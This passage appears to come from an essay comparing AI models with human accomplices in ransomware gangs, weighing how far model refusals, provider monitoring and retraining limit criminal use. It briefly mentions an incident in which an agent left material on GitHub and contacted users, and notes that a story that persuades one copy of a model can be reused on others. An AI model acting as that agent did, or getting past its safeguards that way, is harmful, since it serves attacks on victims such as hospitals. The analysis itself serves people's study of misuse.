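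A gang can also overcome a person's doubts in ways that do not work on a model. Conti offered its reluctant programmer a raise, but a model earns nothing from the ransom, has no family to support and will not move to a rival gang for a better commission. A developer can also change a model's behaviour for every customer at once, whereas nobody can retrain the affiliates of a Russian-speaking gang. If even part of the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is real restraint, Anthropic achieved it within a few months.

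Providers can also do some of what a human leaker does, without a gang member first having to fall out with the boss. They keep records, and they can warn victims or call the police. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to tell the users it had contacted.

These limits are easy to improve because every copy of a model shares them, but that also makes them easier to defeat. Human accomplices have different consciences, so an argument that satisfies one may not satisfy the next. A criminal who finds a story that persuades one copy of a model can probably reuse it on other copies to attack many victims, at least until the provider notices.

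A refusal is also less useful than an objection from someone with influence. When Tinker told his colleagues about the nurse's post, he changed how the gang handled Ascension. A model that declines to write a script blocks only that request, and the user may write the code himself or turn to another model.

A closely monitored commercial model would probably hold back more often than a typical ransomware affiliate, even though Mythos 5 without its filters did very badly. It is harder to tell whether a refusal would stop the criminal. The provider has a real chance to stop him if he needs the best commercial model to break into a hospital, but if an open-weight model can do the job well enough, the refusal delays him by little more than the time it takes to download one.
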